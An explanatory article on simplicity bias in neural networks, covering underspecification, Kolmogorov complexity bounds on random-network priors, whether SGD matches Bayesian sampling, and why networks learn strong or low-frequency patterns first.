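# Simplicity bias in deep learning and what it offers for building reliable AI systems

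## Why training data do not settle what a network learns

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions when many functions fit their training data equally well. Neural networks are the programs behind most current AI, from image classifiers to chatbots, and deep learning means building them in many layers and training them on many examples. The examples alone never determine how the trained network will treat an input that was not among them. Something else must also influence its behavior, and many researchers think simplicity bias describes much of that influence. The influence matters for safety because it governs what an AI system does in situations its developers did not cover.

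### Parameters and training

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and outputs numbers, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". To compute the outputs, it repeatedly multiplies, adds and applies a fixed nonlinear step. The multipliers make up most of the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of parameters. Each setting of the parameters gives one function, and training is a search for a good setting. The developer picks a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. Gradient descent then computes whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, adjusts all the parameters at once, and repeats. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes each round of adjustments from a small random batch of examples.

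A model with two inputs and two parameters, a and b, shows how training data can leave a model's behaviour on new inputs undetermined. Its output is a times the first input plus b times the second. Its only training example has inputs (1, 1) and correct output 2, so every pair of parameters that sums to 2 fits perfectly. On the new input (1, 0), the output is a, which could be any number. Gradient descent still reaches one particular pair, which depends on the starting values. Both parameters affect the loss equally on the training example, so they move by equal amounts. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1) and outputs 1 on the new input, while a run that starts at (1, −1) ends at (2, 0) and outputs 2.

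The run from zero also ends at the perfect fit with the smallest parameters. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) recounts the proven result that SGD, when started at zero, finds this solution in linear models with at least as many parameters as examples. It does so even though the algorithm has no explicit preference for small parameters.

Large networks can usually fit their training data in very many ways. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the labels on a set of training images with random ones, which destroyed any relation between image and label, and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but their error on unseen images was 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes.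 The generalisation gap, meaning accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on unseen data of the same kind, was therefore about 90 percentage points. The same kinds of network do well on unseen images when they are trained on the true labels.

According to Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), extra parameters make fitting easy and shift the difficulty to generalisation. The random-label experiment also undercuts an older explanation of why learning works, which is that a model predicts well because it can express too few functions to fit noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this explanation can't be saved by supposing that SGD only ever reaches a small, well-behaved subset of the functions a network can express, since SGD did reach functions that fit the random labels.

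### Counting the functions that fit

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, study functions that take seven binary inputs and answer yes or no, a setting in which the alternatives can be counted exactly. There are 2^7 = 128 possible combinations of inputs, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 such functions. If the training data fix 64 of the answers, the other 64 are free, so 2^64 functions, about 1.8 × 10^19, fit the data without error. Only one of them gives the right answer for every combination. The count is far larger in realistic problems. With ten classes and a thousand unseen images, there are 10^1000 ways to label the images.

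A learner that picked at random among the 2^64 candidates would do no better than a coin flip on the remaining inputs, because for each one, half the candidates output yes and half output no. Networks do much better than that when the true function is simple, so they are not picking at random.

### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorem

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method choose one function over another when both fit the training data. In the two-parameter example, it was the starting point and the rule for making nudges. Bartlett and colleagues, in *Deep learning* (2021), describe the training algorithm as inducing a bias that selects one of the models that fit the data exactly. An inductive bias can be a hard restriction, such as considering only straight lines, or a soft preference among solutions. Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*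 (2025) that learning needs only a soft preference. Simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards simple functions. In neural networks it must be soft, because the random-label experiment shows that they can still learn complicated functions.

A bias towards simplicity is not an advantage in general. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) restates a result from the 1990s that every learner, averaged over all possible yes/no problems, gets 50% of unseen examples right. In the column of 128 answers, fixing the 64 training answers leaves 2^64 possible completions. On any unseen input, half of these completions have "yes" and half have "no", so any prediction is right in half of them. A learner that favours simple functions therefore does no better on average than one that favours complicated functions, and neither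 beats random guessing. Wolpert, who proved an early version of the result, applies it in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) to two scientists who share the same favourite algorithms but amount to different learners. The theorem gives no prior reason to trust one scientist's hypothesis over the other's.

A preference for simplicity therefore helps only if the patterns that people want networks to learn are simpler than most possible patterns. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the more sceptical reading that all learning algorithms equally lack justification. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), they argue that the theorems assume algorithms that take in only data. Many standard algorithms also take in a model, which represents a bias, and it is fair to expect only that they do as well as possible relative to that model. This seems right, but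 the relevant bias in neural networks still needs justification, because it is mostly a by-product that no one chose.

### What counts as simple

The most general definition of simplicity comes from the theory of computation. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, write it as K_U(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, where U is the machine that runs the program, p is a program and |p| is its length in bits. Compare two strings of 32 bits:

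- 01010101010101010101010101010101
- 01101000111010110010111000110101

A program for the first can be "print 01 sixteen times". The second has no evident pattern, and the obvious program prints it in full. The difference grows with length, since a string of n zeros takes only about log2(n) bits, enough to state n, while an irregular string of the same length takes about n. Each yes/no function can be described in the same way, as a string of 128 answers. "Always no" takes about 7 bits plus some fixed overhead, while a function whose answers are chosen by coin toss takes about 128.

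Most strings are irregular. Goldblum and colleagues quote a bound showing that at most one string in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. The no-free-lunch result is bleak because it averages over all possible targets, and almost all of them have no pattern to find.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Any program that generates a string gives an upper bound on the string's complexity, but a shorter program may exist. File compressors also give upper bounds, which can be far too high. For example, a standard compressor finds no pattern in the digits of π, although a short program generates them.

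The value also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which a single symbol prints the second string above, making that string very simple. The values in two general-purpose languages differ by at most the length of a translator from one to the other. This difference hardly matters for very long strings, but the translator may be longer than a 128-bit string. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that individual models are simple only relative to a language, and that the choice of language is part of the inductive bias. Counting parameters does not solve the problem. The family of curves sin(αx) has one parameter, yet varying α can reproduce every yes/no labelling of some arbitrarily large sets of points. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* that a broadly applicable measure of simplicity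 for trained networks has been elusive.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real patterns are simple. They used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tables from unrelated fields, and on most datasets the result was far smaller than random labels would allow. This is strong evidence that real labels are not random, but weaker evidence that patterns that are simple for a given network are also true. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that "the world is simple" is a poor explanation of machine learning's success if that success is the main evidence for it. They consider the more modest possibility that simple patterns get into datasets partly through the way people collect and organise data. If so, some of these patterns may be absent from the inputs a system receives later.

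### When the inputs change

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to have this problem. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, which leaves 56 waterbirds on land. A standard network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 97.3% on test images weighted to the same mix of backgrounds, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. To a large extent, the network was classifying images by the background instead of the bird.

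The background here is a shortcut (or spurious feature), an easy feature that predicts the label in training but stops doing so after a distribution shift. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use, such as a move to a region where ducks often stand on grass. The bird's shape is a robust feature, one that still predicts the label after the shift. The training images included exceptions to the background rule, and the network fitted all of them. It probably memorised many of them individually, since what it learned from them generalised poorly to new exceptions.

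Underspecification occurs when many functions fit the training data but behave differently on other inputs. It also occurs in models other than neural networks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) fits a textbook epidemic model to simulated early case counts. Those counts determine only the rate of growth, which depends on how fast the disease spreads and how long people stay infectious. Many combinations of the two produce the same early curve, but their forecasts of the peak differ by orders of magnitude.

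They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same data, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test set, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated one. The seed plays the same role as the starting point in the two-parameter example.

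Some shortcuts are not caused by underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink carried information about the doctors' judgment that the image might otherwise lack, so the most accurate function on such data has to use it. Fixing this requires different data or a different objective, because inductive bias decides the outcome only where the data also allow a robust solution that fits about as well.

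### Reliability and the three senses of simplicity bias

Here, a system is reliable if it behaves as intended on inputs unlike its training data and if people can foresee its failures. Engineers often use the word more broadly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and limits on how much harm a failure does. The second and third are closest to the definition used here. The study measured 15 models released over 24 months and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, so accuracy is a poor measure of reliability. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect such problems. Two networks that perform equally well on the training set can compute their answers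 in different ways and so generalise differently, and a test reveals the difference only if it includes inputs on which they disagree.

Knowing which of the fitting functions a network tends towards would help with both halves of the definition, and simplicity bias is the main proposal for what that is. The term covers three separate claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others. The first, about random networks, is that a network with randomly drawn parameters is far more likely, before any training, to compute a given simple function than a given complex one. The second, about order of learning, is that a network learns simple patterns early in training and complex ones later. The third, about choice of feature, is that when several features predict the label, the trained network relies mainly on the simplest, even if another would predict the label better after a distribution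 shift. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) cites work on all three claims together.

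## Networks with random parameters favour simple functions

Training usually starts from random parameters, so a network computes some function before it has learned anything. If training mostly selects functions that fit the data from among those that random parameters often produce, then a bias towards simple functions before training also influences what trained networks do. The evidence for this initial bias is strong in small networks, but its link to training is more contested.

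### From parameters to functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting of the parameters to the function that the network computes with it. Many settings give the same function. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes the function f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

Here θ is the full list of parameters, p(θ) is the distribution they are drawn from (usually a bell curve centred on zero), and N(θ) is the function the network computes with those parameters. The term 1[N(θ) = f] equals 1 if that function is f and 0 otherwise, so the integral gives the share of random draws that produce f. Researchers can estimate this share by drawing parameters many times and counting how often f results.

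Even a single neuron has an uneven prior, meaning that random parameters produce some functions more often than others. Suppose a neuron takes one binary input x, has parameters w and b, and outputs "yes" if wx + b is above zero and "no" otherwise. It can compute four functions: always yes, always no, copy the input, and reverse the input. The answer for x = 0 depends on the sign of b, and the answer for x = 1 on the sign of w + b. If w and b are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, every direction in the plane of (w, b) is equally likely, and "always yes" takes up 135 of the 360 degrees. Each constant function therefore has probability 3/8, while copying and reversing have probability 1/8 each. The neuron favours constants, without being designed to, because b affects both answers and so makes them more likely to agree.

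### The coding-theorem bound

A result from algorithmic information theory, the study of shortest programs, gives a reason to expect something similar in larger networks. If a general-purpose computer runs random bits as a program, any particular program of length l comes up with probability 2^−l. The shortest program for an output x has length K(x), its Kolmogorov complexity, so x appears with probability at least 2^−K(x). In the 1970s, Levin built on work by Solomonoff to prove the coding theorem, which also bounds this probability above by a constant times 2^−K(x).

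Neural networks are not general-purpose computers in this sense, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version for maps that always give an answer. If such a map is short to describe, a short program can run through all its inputs and tabulate how often each output occurs. A standard coding method then gives every output a codeword, with shorter codewords for more frequent outputs. An output with probability P gets a codeword of about 1 − log2(P) bits, which is 11 bits if P is 1/1024. The map and the codeword together are enough to reproduce the output. A frequent output therefore always has a short description, and an output without one must be rare. Applied to networks, the bound is

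P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

The sign ≲ means "at most about", and K̃(f) is a computable stand-in for the Kolmogorov complexity of f. The constants a and b depend on the map and on the chosen stand-in, but not on f. The constant a sets how fast the ceiling falls as complexity rises, and it is usually within a factor of ten of 1. The constant b moves the whole ceiling up or down, and the default guess for it is 0. (Some papers write −b, which changes only its sign.)

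The bias towards simple outputs depends on the map being short to describe. Dingle, Camargo and Louis multiplied strings of 32 bits by a fixed matrix of random +1s and −1s and kept only the signs of the results. Some outputs were much more frequent than others, but frequency was unrelated to complexity, because the matrix contained so much random detail. When they built the matrix from one simple row, shifted by one place each time, the bias towards simple outputs appeared. A neural network meets the requirement even though its random parameters make it look rather like the random matrix. In the definition of P(f), those parameters are the input to the map, and the map is only the network's architecture, which takes a few lines to state.

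The bound is also only an upper limit on probability, so a simple function can be rare. Dingle and colleagues even treat having many simple but improbable outputs as a sign of simplicity bias. Still, most random draws produce outputs whose probability is close to the bound. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* offers an explanation: outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs, and there are too few such inputs to add up to much probability.

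For strings as short as those in these experiments, the bound is an approximation with good empirical support but no full proof. It held in models of RNA folding, daily biological rhythms and financial trading. More recently, *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (2026) found the same roughly exponential upper bound for shapes that assemble themselves from building blocks.

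### Lempel–Ziv complexity

Most of this work uses Lempel–Ziv complexity in place of K. The measure comes from a method of file compression. The algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, extending each word for as long as it repeats something earlier in the string. A string with many repetitions therefore needs few words. The complexity of an n-bit string is log2(n) times the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading. Strings of all zeros or all ones are a special case and have complexity log2(n).

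Each yes/no function of seven binary inputs can again be written as a string of 128 answers. Since log2(128) = 7, "always no" scores 7. A function whose answers alternate between no and yes splits into three words (0, then 1, then everything else) and scores 21. A string of length n without any pattern splits into roughly n/log2(n) words, so its score is of the same order as n.

The measure misses patterns that do not show up as repetition, and the score depends on the order in which the 128 inputs are listed, so the exact value for a single function is only a rough guide to its complexity. The overall trend seems more reliable, because researchers found similar correlations with quite different measures, such as the length of the shortest logical expression for the function.

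### The first measurements

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis first tested the bound on neural networks in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). Their main network had seven inputs, two layers of 40 neurons and one output. They drew its parameters at random 10^8 times and recorded which function the network computed each time. Some functions came up very often, and these were simple. If all 2^128 possible functions were equally likely, the same function would almost never come up twice. Fitting the bound to the results gave *a* ≈ 0.38 and *b* ≈ 0, which means each extra Lempel–Ziv word lowers the bound on a function's probability by a factor of about six.

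The network is large enough to express complex functions, so its size doesn't explain the bias towards simple ones. It was trained to reproduce in full each of 1,000 functions picked uniformly at random, nearly all of which must be complex, and it succeeded every time.

They also trained the network on half of the 128 inputs and compared it with an unbiased learner, which picks uniformly at random among all functions that fit the training data. When the target (the function that generated the labels) was simple, the network found simpler functions than the unbiased learner and made fewer errors on the other half. This fits the idea that simplicity bias causes good generalisation but does not establish it, because networks differ from an unbiased learner in many ways and the experiment could not reduce the bias without changing the rest of the network.

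### Why a weaker bias is not enough

Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way to weaken the simplicity bias. The final version of their study, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), uses a network with ten layers of 40 neurons and the activation function tanh. (An activation function is the fixed nonlinear step in each layer, and tanh is S-shaped.) They drew the weights from a bell curve and varied its standard deviation, here called the weight scale, from 1 to 8. At a large weight scale, such a network becomes chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and its simplicity bias weakens. Increasing the weight scale has almost no effect on networks that use ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

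For each weight scale, they estimated the prior from 10^8 random draws. For each target, they then trained networks from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, networks with weight scale 1 made far fewer errors than networks with weight scale 8. Networks with weight scale 1 usually settled on a function simpler than the target, while those with weight scale 8 usually settled on a more complex one. The unbiased learner, as expected, did no better than chance. On very complex targets all the learners did badly, as expected from the no-free-lunch theorem.

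This result is surprising because the networks with weight scale 8 were still strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times likelier than the average function. But the average probability is only 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39, so each of the simplest functions has a probability of about 3 × 10^−14 and would come up about once in thirty trillion draws.

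The number of functions with complexity K grows as about 2^K, because there are roughly that many K-bit descriptions. The probability that a random network computes a function of complexity K is this number times the probability of each such function, P(f). If P(f) falls as 2^−K, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If P(f) falls more slowly, the network is more likely to compute a complex function than a simple one, because there are so many more complex functions. The table shows this calculation for an idealised measure of complexity, with relative probabilities and rounded figures.

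| Complexity K | Number of functions | Total if P(f) falls as 2^−K | Total if P(f) falls as 2^(−K/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10^6 | 1 | 10^3 |
| 70 | 10^21 | 1 | 3 × 10^10 |
| 120 | 10^36 | 1 | 10^18 |

In the last column, each function of complexity 20 is about 10^15 times as likely as each function of complexity 120. But a random network is about 10^15 times as likely to compute some function of complexity 120 as some function of complexity 20.

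This is why "each simple function is more likely than each complex one" and "a random network is probably simple" are different statements. The first was true at both weight scales. The second was clearly false at weight scale 8 and, strictly speaking, also false at weight scale 1, where the measured probability was nearly flat across levels of complexity, so a random network was about as likely to be complex as simple. That still makes it much more likely to be simple than a function picked uniformly, which is almost always complex. With probability spread this evenly, the training data can determine how complex the learned function needs to be.

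In a further experiment that supports this account, Mingard and colleagues trained each learner on 100 inputs and discarded any solution whose complexity exceeded a cap. When the cap was below the complexity of the target, the learners usually could not fit the data. As the cap rose above that level, the unbiased learner's errors increased steadily, since it had more wrong functions to choose from. The errors of the network with weight scale 1 hardly changed, because it rarely used the complex functions that the higher cap allowed.

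The researchers then tested networks on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals), with training sets of 1,000 and 5,000 images. Raising the weight scale or adding layers again made tanh networks generalise worse. They measured complexity on images as the share of inputs that have a differently classified point nearby. On MNIST, random networks with weight scale 2 were much more likely to be complex by this measure than those with weight scale 1. When the researchers corrupted 25% or 50% of the training labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the networks more strongly biased towards simplicity shrank.

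The image results agree with those for the small functions, but they are weaker evidence. Networks on images are too large for anyone to count the functions, and the weight scale affects where training starts and how the parameters move, as well as the prior. The researchers also could not make the bias much stronger than it is in ordinary networks, so the experiments provide little evidence about what a stronger bias would do. Later work varies the bias by other means, such as learning an activation function for a task.

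### What depth does

The studies described so far report measurements, whereas *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine* (Fink, 2026) proves exact results for a simplified relative of a neural network. Each layer of this "deep-layered machine" has k nodes, except the top layer, which has one. Each node computes a randomly chosen yes/no function of all the nodes in the layer below, with every such function equally likely. The results concern which function the whole machine computes from its k inputs.

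The answer depends only on how many of the 2^k possible input combinations get a "yes". Suppose a machine of some depth outputs "yes" for a fraction q of the combinations. Adding a layer has the same statistical effect as filling in a new list of answers by flipping a biased coin that gives "yes" with probability q. The fraction therefore drifts at random as layers are added. Once it reaches 0 or 1 it stays there, because the coin then always gives the same answer.

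With two inputs and one layer, each of the 16 possible functions has a probability of 6.25%. With four layers, "always yes" and "always no" have a probability of about 31% each, while "exactly one input is on" falls to 2.3%. The bias also affects functions that are not constant. With three inputs and three layers, a function that outputs "yes" for only one of the eight input combinations is about five times more likely than one that outputs "yes" for four. These biases are strongest at a depth of roughly 2^k layers for k inputs, which is 128 layers for seven inputs. Much deeper machines almost always compute one of the two constant functions.

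A related paper, *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026), connects this to compression. A function picked uniformly at random can be compressed by s bits with probability of about 2^−s. For a machine near the critical depth, the probability is about 1/(2^k + 1) for every s. Mingard and colleagues measured the same flat distribution over levels of complexity at weight scale 1. Fink conjectures that, in general, repeated steps that lose information produce a bias towards simple results. This is plausible, because once a layer maps two inputs to the same output, no later layer can separate them.

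Fink's proof covers a narrow kind of simplicity, though. It shows a bias towards lopsided functions, which are simple, but not towards balanced functions that are simple for some other reason. With seven inputs, for example, "copy the first input", "is the number of ones odd?" and a list of coin tosses that happens to give yes for 64 of the 128 input combinations all have the same probability, even though the first two have very short programs and the third does not.

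His machines also consist of random logical functions instead of weighted neurons, which affects what depth does. Valle Pérez and colleagues reported a stronger bias in deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10, which fits Fink's result. But extra layers made the tanh networks with large weights more chaotic and weakened their bias, so adding layers does not always make networks simpler.

### Whether the prior predicts what training finds

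All of this concerns networks that nobody has trained. The simplest way to connect them to trained networks is to imagine training by luck: draw random parameters again and again, and keep the first network that fits all the training data. The probability of ending up with a function f that fits is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where S is the training data and P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit S. This is Bayes' rule, and the result is the Bayesian posterior. Among the functions that fit, it keeps exactly the preferences of the prior. The procedure is hopelessly slow for real networks, but its result is a prediction that researchers can compare with what SGD finds.

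Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared trained networks with Bayesian sampling in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. In their main experiment, a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons learned from 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They identified the learned function by its answers on 100 other images, so 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible functions fit the training data. They trained the network a million times from different random starting points. For the Bayesian side, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that matches a random network of unlimited width.

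The two methods mostly found the same functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples, and a few dozen functions accounted for 90% of each. For the common functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close when the average function has a probability of about 10^−30. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. The researchers found similar agreement for other architectures, for film reviews instead of images, and for several variants of SGD. They concluded that the prior is the main source of inductive bias and that SGD makes smaller adjustments.

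This is good evidence that SGD doesn't do something very different from random sampling, but it is weaker than it first appears. Any two accurate classifiers agree on most of 100 images, so some overlap was certain. The study also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so if each image is about equally hard for both methods, their probabilities for whole functions will match almost automatically. It is still notable that a method with no training matches SGD on the difficulty of single images, but this is a more modest result than matching probabilities across 10^30 functions.

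A second dispute is about the Gaussian process, which describes infinitely wide networks, while real networks are finite. Wenzel and colleagues (2020), whom the study itself cites, found larger differences between Bayesian and SGD-trained networks when they sampled finite networks directly. The Gaussian process also leaves out feature learning, in which a network builds new internal features during training. Mingard and colleagues accept in their 2025 paper that SGD probably makes feature learning possible and that this probably helps explain why deep networks beat other methods on large datasets. They also attribute much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 to biases that come from the optimiser. A one-off random draw also doesn't capture the order in which networks learn during training, starting with simple patterns.

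The same paper also tests the small yes/no functions in a way that avoids some of these problems. If a function is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs, it fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 examples about 0.1% of the time. The researchers computed this probability for the best few functions at each level of complexity and multiplied it by the prior probability of that level. This predicts, without training any network, how complex the learned function will be. The predictions followed the main trends in SGD-trained networks, for weight scales 1 and 8 and for targets of different complexity. This is probably the strongest reason to think that the weight scale affects generalisation mainly through the prior, although the result is limited to networks with seven inputs.

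The main gap for reliability is that the comparison on digits cannot detect differences that appear only after a distribution shift, because it identifies a function by its labels on 100 unseen images of the same kind as the training images. Even if SGD samples almost perfectly from the prior by this measure, we may not be able to predict from the prior how a trained network will treat unfamiliar inputs.

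### Short programs that networks find hard

Networks don't favour every function with a short program, even though the bound uses an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity. For example, a very short program can copy a binary number from input to output, but copying is surprisingly hard to learn for a fully connected feed-forward network, where data pass once from input to output and every connection has its own weight. If the training set contains only odd numbers, the last digit is always 1. Always outputting 1 fits that digit perfectly, and the network will tend to get even numbers wrong. Even if it has learned to copy every other digit, that doesn't help it copy the last one, because those digits use different weights.

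The function that recognises palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, also has low Kolmogorov complexity but occupies a tiny part of the parameter space. A program can loop over the string and compare each symbol with the one in the mirrored position, and the code stays the same size however long the string is. A feed-forward network has no loop, so for a string of 100 bits it needs 50 separate comparisons, each with its own weights, and a random draw would have to get all of them right at once.

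All of this is consistent with the bound, which is only an upper limit, but it suggests that Kolmogorov complexity is the wrong measure of what these networks favour. In the online discussion *Parsing Chris Mingard on neural networks*, the blog post's author agrees that it is not the best choice here. Circuit size may be a closer match for feed-forward networks. It is the number of elementary operations a function needs when each one has to be built separately. The two measures differ for palindromes, which need a large circuit but only a short program.

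Researchers have recently tried to connect both notions to the size of a network's weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that a preference for small weights is already a strong preference for short programs. It credits Jacot (2025) with proving a similar equivalence between small weights and small circuits. Which notion fits a network better probably depends on whether the network can reuse its weights. For instance, copying is easy for a network that applies the same weights at every position, because it has to learn the rule only once.

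The bound implies that a function that comes up often in random networks has a short description, but not that every function with a short description comes up often. The behaviour a developer wants may therefore take only one sentence to state and still be a function that the network is very unlikely to find.

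## Training picks up simple patterns first

The second sense of simplicity bias is that, during training, a network fits simple structure in its data before complex structure. This claim concerns the path that gradient descent takes, whereas the prior over functions describes networks before training. Experiments on images, waves and text support the claim. But the order depends on the training algorithm, and it does not by itself determine what the network computes when training ends.

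### Early findings

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, asked whether networks that can memorise random labels also learn real ones by memorising. They gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy on images held back from training. This accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training data, then fell as they fitted the random labels. The networks had learned the general patterns first and memorised the exceptions later. The paper also measured complexity by the share of inputs with a differently classified point nearby, a measure Mingard and colleagues later used on images. This share rose during training, and rose most when the networks began to fit the random labels.

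In another test, researchers trained a network for a single pass through the data from 100 different random starts. The network classified some real images correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. When the researchers replaced the images with random noise, all examples were about equally hard. This makes sense if some real images are easy because they fit patterns that many images share. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) concludes that there is sufficient evidence that networks learn simple patterns first. It attributes this to images of the same class producing similar gradients, which add up, while the gradients from mislabelled images conflict and partly cancel.

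Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, made the vague word "pattern" more precise by comparing networks with linear classifiers, which only add up weighted pixels and check the total against a threshold. They measured how much information a network's answers F give about the labels Y, written I(F;Y), and how much F adds once the linear classifier's answers L are known, written I(F;Y|L). The difference is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains.

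Nakkiran and colleagues trained a network to tell the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When the network first did as well as a linear classifier, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's success. A random classifier that was equally informative about the labels would have explained only 31%, so the early network was closer to the linear classifier than equal performance alone would imply. This result applies to images like those in the training set. Nakkiran and colleagues stress that the boundary between the network's two answers may already be very complex, so even an early network could behave in complicated ways on unfamiliar inputs.

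A third group defined simplicity by frequency. A low-frequency function changes slowly as its input changes, and a high-frequency one changes quickly. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest and missing it added far more to the error. This tendency is called spectral bias. When the researchers randomly nudged the parameters of trained networks, the fast waves broke down sooner than the slow ones, which suggests that functions with fast waves take up less of the parameter space.

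*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) shows that spectral bias also appears in realistic image classifiers. However, training changes that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. The smoothest function is therefore not always the best, and a good classifier seems to be smooth near the data but free to change quickly elsewhere.

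The bias is a nuisance in some applications. The review *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) describes the trouble it causes when networks solve differential equations, whose solutions can contain a wide range of frequencies. The review also cites evidence of spectral bias under training methods other than gradient descent, such as L-BFGS.

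### Why strong patterns come first

The mechanism is easiest to see in a two-layer network with no nonlinear step between the layers. Such a network can express only linear functions, but it still learns in stages. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked these out exactly in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

A pattern here is a combination of inputs that varies together with a combination of outputs. Its strength, s, measures how much they vary together over the whole training set. (Mathematically, s is a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs.) For a network learning to list the traits of living things, the difference between plants and animals gives a strong pattern because it affects many traits, while the difference between two kinds of finch gives a weak one because it affects few.

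For a single pattern, the network behaves like a chain of two weights: w₁ leads into the hidden layer and w₂ leads out of it. Their product a = w₁w₂ is the size of the pattern in the network, and the network has learned the pattern fully when a = s. Gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a)

τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)

The constant τ sets the unit of time and is larger when the learning rate is smaller. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so when both are tiny, both grow slowly. If they start out equal, the two equations combine into one:

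τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The solution is an S-shaped curve. The pattern grows exponentially at first, at a rate proportional to its strength, and levels off as a approaches s. Starting from size a₀, it reaches half its final size at time

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀)

With a₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 3 takes about 1.3τ and a pattern of strength 1 takes about 3.5τ. The table gives the share of each pattern the network has learned at different times.

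| Time | Strength 3 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 12% | 0.7% |
| 2τ | 98% | 5% |
| 3τ | 100% | 29% |
| 4τ | 100% | 75% |
| 5τ | 100% | 96% |

At time 2τ, the network has almost finished learning the strong pattern and has barely begun to learn the weak one. If training stopped then, the network would compute a simpler function than the one that best fits the data.

The network learns the patterns in stages because it has two layers. In a one-layer network, the equation is τ da/dt = s − a, and every pattern that starts from zero reaches half its final size at about 0.7τ, however strong it is. Learning in stages also needs a small starting value. With a₀ = 0.1 instead of 0.001, the two half-way times are about 0.6τ and 1.1τ, so the patterns grow almost together.

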